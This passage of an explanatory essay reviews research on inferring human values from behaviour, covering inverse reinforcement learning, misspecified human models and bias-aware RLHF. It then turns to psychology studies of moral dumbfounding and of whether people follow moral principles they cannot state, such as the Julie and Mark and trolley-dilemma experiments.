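| Planner used to infer the reward | Moves predicted correctly on new grids | Share of maximum reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of rational planning | 26% | 98% |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 64% | 89% |
| Learned, with no such start | 72% | 3% |

The planner that was learned without assuming near-rationality predicted the agent best but was almost useless for finding out what the agent wanted. The exact model's low prediction score may be partly explained by the fact that several moves are often equally good. Still, the theorem would lead us to expect that a planner could predict behaviour well and fail to identify what the agent wants.

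The exact model was also unreliable, averaging only 72% across all twelve agents and falling below 10% for two of those that made random slips. Shah and colleagues suggest combining flexible learning with what we know about human biases. All their agents were simulated, so they could check each inferred reward against the true one, which nobody can do for a person.

### When the model of people is wrong

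Irrationality can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a rational agent walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers, so its path doesn't reveal its preference. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it likes better, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from its path. The danger comes from getting the bias wrong, and any model of people will be wrong to some extent.

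Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny, deliberately designed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. If those conditions hold, more accurate models of human behaviour should steadily improve value learning.

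Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a less encouraging result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that if an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. This is because some parts of a reward cancel out over time at one discount rate, and so don't affect behaviour, but don't cancel at a slightly different rate. This is compatible with the earlier result because Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, including rewards that no real person may have.

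Even the standard assumption that people's errors are random slips is stronger than it looks. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that a person who fitted it perfectly would know exactly how good each action is and then choose with some randomness. Real people are often still finding out what they like.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which no record of choices, however long, can reveal a bias. A user repeatedly picks between two options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but recognises only 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The options therefore seem to the user to succeed 78% and 54% of the time, and the user chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if those were the true rates. In simulations of this kind, algorithms given only the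 choices identified biased users no better than chance.

Interfering with the outcomes of a user's choices can work better than watching. If an observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. But the test can fail when the user's misperception doesn't depend on their beliefs, and a real person might persist because they are right. Biechy and colleagues add that so many forced failures would be too disruptive in practice, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users.

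### Letting a model judge the judgments

RLHF raises the same difficulty. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to raters' choices that look biased. They add a reliability factor, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula and set it separately for each comparison:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the predicted chance of choosing an option that scores three points higher than the alternative from 95% to 57%, so the model can attribute a surprising choice to unreliability without changing its scores much. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and a high estimate lowers β.

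Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known biases, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time when trained with β varying between choices, and less than 2% of the time when β was the same for every choice. It had scored 42.4% before this training.

The normative assumption here comes from the language model that judges the choices. For some biases the model's scores were reversed, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide whether to flip them. This is a small version of the reversed-reward problem, and solving it required outside information. For biases that the model could barely detect, the method improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

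Horter and colleagues recognise that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They say they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for a probability puzzle with a right answer. But no comparable evidence shows that excusing a film download is a mistake, so the result would depend on what the judging model had learned about copying.

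### What other evidence could help

A person's other values can help expose an error. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. If we already know Ben hates anchovies, he probably took the can by mistake. We can also infer new values from old ones. Most of us are confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because we assume they value their health. Similarly, if someone has always objected to firms that underpay their workers, they may well object to the AI company for the same reason. These inferences are reliable only if people mostly pursue what they value and we have already identified some of their values correctly.

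How someone reaches a decision is informative too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She might want his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. If she works out her chances from the cards and calls because they are good, she wants the money. If she judges from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand and calls anyway, she wants him to win. The two calls look the same from across the table. To apply this to real people, though, we would need to know what the processes in their brains represent.

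It is much easier to ask people for their reasons, second thoughts and views of their own mistakes. If the person in the running example tells us, "I know I shouldn't download films, but I do it anyway," self-serving bias becomes a more natural explanation than a hidden principle. But talking is also behaviour, and a planner could produce that sentence whether or not it was true. The sentence counts as evidence only if we assume that people report their values fairly accurately, and that assumption has to be tested by experiment.

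Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned that people's views of their own mistakes vary. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other studies they cite found that the order of survey questions affects people's judgments of their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. An algorithm that asks someone whether a verdict was a mistake may therefore get different answers depending on when and how it asks, and it needs another assumption to decide which to trust.

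## If people cannot justify a judgment, do they lack a reason for it?

Since behaviour alone doesn't separate values from errors, we might ask people why they judge as they do, but often they can't say. For example, someone may insist that it is wrong for a company to train an AI model on artists' work, fail to defend the claim, and still believe it. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people keep a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it. Dumbfounded people may have no reason, or they may have one that they can't put into words.

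Most of the research uses a single story, in which a brother and sister sleep together and nobody comes to harm.

### Julie and Mark

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) made the story well known. Julie and Mark are brother and sister, college students travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers deliberately made the story harmless because people in Western countries usually cite harm when they condemn something.

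They interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. When a student condemned the couple, the interviewer played devil's advocate, mainly by saying that nobody was harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. At the start, 20% of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

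*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015) describes the other tasks the students faced. They heard a story about cannibalism, and one about a man who must steal to save the life of someone he loves. The experimenter offered them juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and asked them to sign away their souls after death. The researchers expected the students to reason in the ordinary way about the theft, but to react strongly and without explanations to everything else.

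In an interview with Sommers (2005), Jonathan Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". On his account, people who hear the story feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong because of it, and look for reasons afterwards. They keep their judgment when those reasons fail because it was never based on them.

The percentages don't establish this. The 68% who still condemned the act at the end include anyone who had a good answer to the interviewer, or who thought of one and kept quiet. People also don't usually give up a belief just because they lost one argument to someone who prepared for it. The sample was tiny, too, and McHugh (2018) notes in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the study was still the only direct evidence for dumbfounding when he began his own experiments.

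### Did anyone believe the story?

A reader who doubts that what Julie and Mark did was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn them. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the couple would keep the secret (83 on average), but much less believable that the couple's relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

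The researchers then interviewed 28 other students and reproduced the original effect. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none of them changed their minds when the interviewer said that no harm had occurred or would occur. But the average number of reasons they chose from a list of possible harms fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

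Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

The students dropped some reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Several had objected that the act *could* have harmed the couple, which is true even if it didn't. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them still ended up saying they had no strong reason. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the interview changed what people were willing to say much more than what they believed.

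The original interviewer also told students that disgust doesn't make an act wrong, which ruled out one kind of reason in advance. Some people think it does, and Haidt's own later questionnaires treat that as a genuine moral view. Disgust is even more clearly a reason in the cockroach case, where someone who refuses the juice because drinking it would be revolting has given a good reason, even if the cockroach is sterile.

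In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who had no reason. Fifty-three students judged the story. Four weeks later, they reported whether they believed it was harmless and chose between two principles: that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. The researchers counted students as lacking a reason only if they believed the story was harmless and chose the first principle.

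That left 14 students, four of whom had condemned the act. In a follow-up interview, one of the four changed her judgment and another changed her principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth saw the conflict and kept both views. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53 and argue that this is no different from zero.

The drop from four students to one may itself be a result of pressure. It came after interviewers asked students to review their answers and pointed out inconsistencies, and Royzman explains the original result by saying that students give way to pressure in interviews. The count before this review, four out of 53, is significantly more than zero.

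Reasons and verdicts do seem to go together. About 32 of the 39 students who expected harm or chose the stricter principle condemned the act, compared with four of the 14 who did neither. But people who think an act is wrong tend to assume that it does harm, so some students may have condemned Julie and Mark first and predicted harm afterwards. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, and reply that the students still sincerely believed in the harm. That is a good reply to the claim that the students had no reason, but it doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment.

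### Condemning the risk

People can also accept that nobody was harmed and still object to the risk. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Julie and Mark also didn't know beforehand that no harm would come of what they did. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested whether objections to risk could explain people's judgments.

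In their version Julie and Mark are first cousins, which made the verdicts less one-sided. People who thought it more likely that the act could have caused harm tended to judge it more wrong (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for the cannibalism story was 0.42. The researchers then gave one group of readers three ways the act could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Another group read about irrelevant differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. The first group rated the wrongness of the cousins' behaviour 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second group rated it 4.6. The cannibalism story showed a similar difference.

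So thinking about risk makes people somewhat harsher, but the effect is small, and a list of possible disasters might also suggest to readers that the experimenter disapproves. Feelings could still matter more than risk, because when the researchers asked about disgust, it predicted judgments better than perceived risk did in five of their six stories. They point out that disgust and perceived risk are correlated, so we can't tell from correlations which one is responsible, and that earlier research on dumbfounding hadn't tested this by manipulating people's emotions.

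They also argue that people who can't immediately state a reason may still have one. Incest is hard to talk about, and many people have never had to explain what is wrong with it. This is plausible, but it makes it very difficult to refute the claim that people have reasons. If failing to give a reason doesn't count against having one, we need some other evidence that the reason is there.

### Agreeing with a reason is not enough

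One way to test whether people have a reason for a judgment is to show them the reason and see if they agree with it, as Royzman did with the two principles. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, use a story about two friends to show that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their judgment. John suggests going for a swim. Pat says no, because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John adds that there is a surfing competition on, so the beach will be packed. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. He agrees with this reason, but he had decided to stay at home before he heard it.

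They propose two further tests. People should be able to articulate the reason before anyone suggests it to them, and they should apply it in other cases. A reason that someone endorses but never articulates or applies may be one they picked up after making the judgment, as Pat did.

The researchers tried this in three online studies of the original Julie and Mark story. Participants judged the act and explained their judgment in their own words. They then read counterarguments and chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Anyone who chose the last answer counted as dumbfounded. The researchers then set aside participants who seemed to have a reason, using a stricter definition of "having a reason" each time.

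| Who counts as having a reason | Study 1 (110 people) | Study 2 (111 people) | Study 3 (502 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody set aside | 20 of 110 dumbfounded | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| People who endorse a harm or norm reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| People who endorse a reason and also articulate it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| The same, but those who rely on harm must also apply it | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

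In the largest study, nine people count as dumbfounded under Royzman's definition and 69 under the strictest one. The disagreement is therefore about the 60 people who said they couldn't think of a reason but had agreed with one elsewhere in the survey. Royzman would say they have a reason and failed to mention it, while McHugh and colleagues would say nothing connects the reason to their judgment.

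The researchers' best evidence comes from the people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. In Study 3, 66 of these 125 people also endorsed a harm or norm reason for condemning it. That reason clearly wasn't guiding their judgment, because they didn't condemn it. When the researchers required people to articulate the reason as well, the number fell to seven, which they take as a sign that the stricter definition is more accurate.

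This is a good reason not to rely on endorsement alone. But a low number doesn't show that the stricter definition is better, because a definition under which nobody ever had a reason would reduce the number to zero. We would also need to know how many people with genuine reasons the stricter definition misses, and the studies can't measure that. A reason also doesn't have to convince everyone who accepts it. One person may expect Julie and Mark to regret what they did and still think it is their own business, while another may condemn them because of the same expected regret.

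The articulation test has a more basic problem as a way of finding hidden principles, because someone who follows one will always fail the test. It works well for identifying people who are conscious of their reasons and can readily state them, but we can't use it to determine whether the others have reasons.

Passing it doesn't prove much either, because people also give reasons that don't drive their judgments. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* which found that people debating women's bodily autonomy often use arguments about harm strategically, without sincerely relying on them. Such people could state a reason right away, but it would be a poor guide to their other judgments.

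### What boxing can tell us

Following a principle in new cases is therefore the most promising of the three tests. To see whether people applied the harm principle, McHugh and colleagues asked them to rate two people who do something that could have harmful consequences for either of them. They also asked whether boxing was wrong, and whether contact sports such as rugby were. Hardly anyone condemns all of these. In Study 2, only one of 111 people articulated, endorsed and consistently applied the harm principle.

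The researchers conclude that a general harm principle probably doesn't underlie people's moral judgments. That seems right, but few people would have defended a principle so broad that it forbids driving to the shops. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark but enjoys boxing may be inconsistent, or may follow a narrower principle that treats the two cases differently.

Consent alone doesn't distinguish boxing from what Julie and Mark did, since the boxers and the couple all agreed to take part. Under each of the principles below, an ordinary boxing match is permissible and what Julie and Mark did is wrong, provided we think the couple took the risk in question.

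| Possible principle | A new case that would test it | Verdict if the person follows the principle |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to endanger a close family relationship for fun | A brother and sister play a high-stakes poker game that could turn them against each other | Wrong |
| It is wrong to take risks that no rules or referee keep in check | Two friends hold a bare-knuckle fight in a garage | Wrong |
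| It is wrong to risk lasting psychological harm for fun, but not physical injury | Two friends dare each other to watch footage that may haunt them for years | Wrong |

None of the participants answered questions like these, so we can't say how many of them had a narrower principle. McHugh and colleagues explicitly allow for more specific harm principles, but their strictest definition doesn't. Under it, a person who wrote that the couple would damage their relationship, and later agreed with this, still counts as having no harm-based reason if they approve of rugby. Without the boxing and sport questions, the figure for Study 3 is 52 out of 294 instead of 69 out of 345, and the lower figure is safer to use.

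People who rated the general description of a risky activity first judged it more harshly than those who had already read about boxing or contact sports. The researchers think the sports reminded people of acceptable risks. We would expect this effect from someone who held a narrow principle but had been stating it too broadly, but also from someone who had no principle and just reacted to whichever example was in front of them.

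We can't tell from one unexpected answer about boxing which of these people we are dealing with. We have to work out what narrower principle would explain the answer, then test it on a case the person hasn't judged yet. If the principle about family relationships predicts that they will condemn the poker game, and they do, that is some evidence for the principle. If they approve of the game and we add an exception for card games, we are again describing options more finely until everyone is consistent.

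### When "it's just wrong" is the reason

There is also disagreement about how to classify people who say "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". In the 2020 studies, the researchers counted such answers as articulating the norm principle, to avoid being accused of inflating dumbfounding, but they didn't test whether people applied that principle to other cases. Counting these answers as dumbfounding instead raises the total in Study 3 by 50 people, from 18% of the sample to 27%. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found a similar gap in two earlier samples, where 16% and 20% of people admitted that they had no reason, rising to 24% and 32% when such answers were included.

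McHugh and colleagues think these people are probably dumbfounded too, because repeating what you feel is different from giving a reason for it. Royzman's interviews suggest otherwise. When students said things like "It's immoral" and the interviewer asked them to elaborate, all six explained that the act broke a moral rule. In his final study, students who thought that breaking moral norms is wrong in itself also had to explain why. About 71% of the reasons they gave were about bad consequences in general.

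These students seem to think of incest as many of us think of breaking promises. A particular broken promise may hurt nobody, but we can still object to it because everyone is better off when people keep their word. Pointing out that Julie and Mark are fine doesn't answer that objection. But the students may have come up with this objection only when the researchers asked, just as Pat came up with the surfing competition.

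### Judgments that people learn without reasons

Even the cautious figures include some people who condemn an act but can't find a reason that satisfies them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests how this might happen. People learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, much as they learn to classify other things. For most acts, they also hear arguments about why the act is wrong, but people rarely discuss taboos. They call the act wrong, perhaps express disgust, and change the subject. As a result, they have very little practice defending the judgment, even though they make it often.

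*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case from January 2016, when a petitions committee in Scotland rejected a proposal to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee took less than a minute and didn't debate any of the arguments. The researchers add that people can learn moral categories without putting them into words. If a colleague called Sam starts sharing someone else's secrets, you may change the subject and tell Sam less in future without thinking "gossip is wrong".

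If this explanation is correct, dumbfounding could happen with anything people have learned to classify by habit, not just incest or even just moral questions. The explanation is still fairly new, and across seven experiments McHugh found only weak support for two older ones, so nobody has a well-tested account of why some people are dumbfounded and others aren't.

A judgment learned by habit isn't necessarily a mistake. You are probably right to be careful around Sam, and you could work out why if you had to. Other habits would look arbitrary as soon as you examined them. When someone is dumbfounded, we learn that they can't currently defend their judgment, but we still have to find out whether they would keep it after thinking it through.

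The copying example has almost the opposite problem. People argue about AI training constantly, so anyone who dislikes it can quickly find a respectable reason, for example that it is theft, that it destroys jobs, or that it makes rich companies richer. Many will also agree with whichever reason a survey offers them. We will therefore learn less from their explanations than from their answers to new cases, such as whether they also object when a charity trains a model on the same artists' work and gives the model away.

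## Do people follow principles that they cannot state?

A single verdict on Julie and Mark fits any number of rules, so studies of dumbfounding can't show that anyone follows a hidden principle. For that, researchers need to show that one feature changes people's judgments across many cases, and then ask the same people to explain the difference. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did both for three principles about harm:

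- harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm that they allow to happen (the action principle)
- harm that someone uses as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect (the means principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect)
- harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't (the contact principle)

### Eighteen pairs of dilemmas

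On a public website, 332 volunteers read 32 short dilemmas and rated what the main character did, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The dilemmas formed 18 contrasting pairs, six for each of three principles. In these four dilemmas, the character could save five people from a runaway boxcar.

| Character | What the character does | Intended difference from Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows the boxcar | None |
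| Jeff | Decides not to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling | Allows the harm |
| Frank | Pushes the man off the footbridge | Touches the victim |
| Dennis | Pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, but also drops a man in front of it | The death is a side effect |

The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The average difference was about 0.9 points for the action principle and about 0.5 points for each of the other two.

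The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs that the participant had judged in line with one of the principles, reminded them which case they had rated as more permissible, and asked them why. The table shows how the researchers classified the 526 usable answers, some of which fell into more than one row.

| Participant's answer | Action | Means | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that accounts for their ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
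| Was unsure how to explain the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Saw no moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story, or said they had answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Participants could pass the first test by naming any difference that fitted their ratings, but 95% of the adequate answers relied on the principle the researchers were testing. Most participants could therefore state the action principle, but fewer than a third could state the means principle, even though a quarter of them had studied some moral philosophy.

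The means principle is probably harder to state because the difference it depends on is harder to see. Pushing a man looks different from pulling a lever, but Evan and Dennis both pull a lever, and in both cases a man falls and dies. To find the difference, we have to ask whether each plan would still work if the man weren't there, and only Dennis's would. Cushman and colleagues also suggest that the means principle depends on less noticeable features, but they didn't test this.

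Many of these people may have had nothing to explain. The researchers asked only about pairs that a participant had rated in the predicted direction, and some of those differences must have been noise. Noise would make up more of them when a principle has a weak effect, but this doesn't seem to explain the gaps between the principles. Contact had about the same average effect as means, yet almost twice as many answers accounted for contact, and the gaps remained when the researchers adjusted for effect size.

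Cushman and colleagues say that people often rejected the contact principle once they had identified it. One participant felt fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and said "that view is hard to justify now". But there is little evidence that this happened often. The researchers never asked participants whether they accepted the principle, and only 13% of the answers about contact denied that there was a moral difference. Even if all of these people had also named contact, they would account for only 22% of the adequate answers. Some of those who said they had answered by mistake may also have been rejecting the principle. So some people reject the contact principle when they notice its influence, but we can't say that most do, or that they are right to.

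Participants also saw the two cases side by side when they explained their ratings, so they could have worked out the difference at that point. An adequate explanation therefore doesn't show that they had the principle in mind when they judged. Inadequate explanations are more informative, because someone who had deliberately applied a principle earlier in the session should usually be able to name it.

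### Ned and Oscar

The boxcar cases don't isolate the means principle perfectly. Dennis diverts the boxcar and Evan doesn't, so someone who thinks redirecting a threat is better than creating a new one would also be more lenient with Dennis. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a pair of cases without this problem.

Ned and Oscar each see a runaway train heading for five men, and each can throw a switch that sends it briefly onto a side track. In Ned's case, a heavy man is standing on the side track, and hitting him would slow the train enough for the five to escape. In Oscar's case, a heavy object on the side track would slow the train, and a man is standing in front of the object. In both cases, throwing the switch would kill one person and save five, but only Ned needs the man to be there.

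About 2,600 people judged one of these cases before seeing the other. Of those who read about Oscar first, 72% said he may throw the switch, compared with 56% for Ned. The difference appeared in all 16 groups that were large enough to test, including men and women, Catholics, Protestants and people with no religion, and people with and without some background in moral philosophy. The website's visitors came from 120 countries, but most were American, and too few people from other countries judged these two cases to compare nationalities. The pattern is widespread among English-speaking internet users, but these results don't show that it is universal.

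A gap of 16 percentage points could also arise if only 16% of people distinguished between Ned and Oscar. When people judged both cases in one session, 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think the stories were so similar that people repeated their first answer. But some people may have noticed the difference and decided that it didn't matter.

The researchers studied explanations mainly with a more familiar pair of cases. In one, Denise can turn a train away from five people and towards one, and 89% of participants thought this permissible. In the other, Frank can shove a large man in front of a train to save five people, and 11% thought this permissible. This pair can't isolate the means principle, because Frank also touches his victim and creates a new threat. The researchers accepted any factual difference that participants gave as the basis of their judgment, yet they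 still judged 70% of 330 usable explanations inadequate. Some people mentioned a gut feeling. Others said that Denise should save as many lives as possible and that Frank mustn't kill, without explaining why they applied a different rule to each. Of the people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% gave an adequate explanation, compared with 27% of the rest.

These figures leave out another 267 answers that were blank or relied on assumptions that weren't in the story, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. Someone who doubts that shoving the man would work has an ordinary reason to condemn Frank, much like the students who didn't believe that Julie and Mark would be fine. Counting all 267 as good explanations would raise the share of people who could explain their judgments from 30% to 61%, but that is too generous, since some answers were blank and people may have invented others.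 In the 2006 study, participants added facts or blamed a mistake after 9% of the means and contact pairs they judged, but after only 5% of the action pairs, although the researchers had constructed all the stories in the same way. This suggests that people sometimes make up an explanation when they can't find the real one.

The researchers contacted people who had judged only one of the Ned and Oscar cases and asked them about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 condemned Ned and approved of Oscar. The researchers set aside 45 of their explanations as blank or based on added assumptions, and found only three of the remaining 23 adequate.

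This evidence of a hidden principle is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose these people. They contacted only people who had already condemned Ned or approved of Oscar. Anyone in this group who gave a different verdict the second time, for whatever reason, would seem to follow the means principle. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to difficult moral choices can change within two weeks, so some of the 68 probably had no principle to state. The comparison between 72% and 56% avoids this problem because it uses different people's first answers.

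### Grammar or by-product?

John Mikhail, one of the researchers on the 2007 study, compares moral judgment to grammar. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", although few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives. He thinks we analyse actions with just as little awareness. We work out what someone caused and intended, separate the means from the side effects, and base our verdict on this analysis. If he is right, people can follow the means principle consistently without being able to explain it.

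The comparison draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that people are born with some of the structure of grammar and that culture fills in the rest (*Morality and Cognitive Science*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz (2007) finds the evidence for an inborn morality unpersuasive. But hidden principles don't have to be innate, since people can also learn them by habit.

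Unlike judgments about grammar, moral judgments can be wrong even when everyone shares them. English speakers could all be wrong that Ned would do something worse than Oscar, but they can't all be wrong about the usual order of adjectives in English, because that rule just describes how they speak.

In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene explain the same judgments without special moral rules. Suppose John rolls a ball towards some bowling pins, while Jane merely lets a rolling ball carry on towards them. People tend to think that John caused and intended the pins' fall more than Jane did, although nothing moral is at stake. If we replace the pins with a child, John seems more to blame, because people blame those who cause and intend harm. This explains the judgment without a separate rule that actions are worse than omissions.

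Brain imaging showed that a region scientists associate with deliberately applying abstract rules was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions. Activity was highest in the people who condemned omissions. If people were using a rule to excuse omissions, it should have been highest in those who excused them most. Cushman and Greene conclude that it takes extra thought to treat an omission as equally bad as an action. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what people are thinking, but this result suggests that many people who can state the action principle don't consciously apply it when they judge.

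The choice between the two accounts is harder in the case of Ned and Oscar. Physical contact can't explain why people judge them differently, since neither of them touches anyone. People may have a rule against using someone's death as a means, or they may see Ned as intending the death more than Oscar does. If the second account is right, people who think that Ned and Oscar intend the death equally should judge them equally. Cushman and Greene cite studies that found a similar pattern for omissions, in which people who said that actions are more causal than omissions were also much more likely to judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions.

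The two accounts can make different predictions about new cases. If people follow a rule about actions, we would expect them to judge an omission more leniently than an action, even when the omission seems to be the main cause of the harm. If their verdicts come from judgments of cause and intention, we would expect them to condemn that omission about as strongly as an action.

### What people know about their own choices

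People are much better at reporting what influences some everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices, each between two homes or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. The researchers then asked participants how much each feature had mattered and how they had combined the features, and compared the answers with statistical models fitted to the participants' choices.

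In the standard model, a person multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

value of a home = w₁ × size + w₂ × kitchen quality + …

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth about 0.72 to them, while one that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth about 0.58, so they choose the bigger home. But people also take shortcuts. They might weight both features equally, which would lead them to choose the home with the better kitchen, or look only at size and choose the bigger one. The researchers therefore had to identify both the weights and the method each person used.

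The weights that participants reported matched the fitted ones closely. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it completely correctly, compared with 17% by chance. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights.

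Morris and colleagues also showed other people all the choices that one participant had made and paid them to guess that participant's weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that the observers couldn't work out from the choices. They may have noticed how they were choosing or already known their own tastes.

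*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found correlations of about 0.5 for choices among homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs. These figures can't be compared directly with those from Morris and colleagues, because Cash and Oppenheimer calculated the correlation across people for each feature, while Morris and colleagues calculated it across features for each person. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants also made only 14 or 15 choices each, too few for precise estimates. Even simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly would have scored only 0.59 to 0.65, so the correlation of 0.5 should be judged against that range rather than against 1.

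Their test of prediction is more useful for value learning. Participants' stated weights predicted 82 to 84% of their choices among three options, while weights fitted to the same choices predicted 92 to 94%. But when participants in the first home study made new choices a day or two later, most of the fitted weights' advantage disappeared. Across the two days, stated weights predicted about 81% of choices, and weights fitted to 14 choices predicted about 83%.

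We should be careful about applying these results to moral judgments. The tables listed every feature, so participants only had to say how much each one mattered, whereas the participants who explained their verdicts on Evan and Dennis had to find the relevant feature themselves. Morris and colleagues also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. Few people would be embarrassed to say that they care about kitchens, but Morris and colleagues warn that people may not know, or not want to admit, what influences their choices about other people.

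People seem to be partly aware of less obvious influences. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks designed to trigger 11 well-known biases and asked whether and how each bias had affected them. The correlation between what people reported and how much the biases had affected them was between 0.3 and 0.45, which is well above zero but lower than the correlations for homes and films.

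A question about copying can explicitly include profit and scale, so people may be able to report fairly well how much these features matter. They may be less reliable about whether saving money affects their own verdict on downloading films.

### When someone can't name the principle

Suppose a woman condemns Ned, approves of Oscar and can't explain why. She probably didn't weigh whether each of them needed the man to be there, because people can usually report what they have just weighed. But we would expect her to have the same trouble explaining her answers if she follows a hidden principle, sees Ned as intending the death more than Oscar, or answered one of the questions carelessly. To find out whether she was careless, we could give her more pairs of cases that differ in the same way. If she keeps judging the use of someone as a means more harshly, her inability to explain the pattern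 is no reason to dismiss it as noise.

We also can't infer that she would reject the principle if she saw it written down. She might recognise it as what she had been trying to say, or she might disown it, as some people disowned the contact principle.

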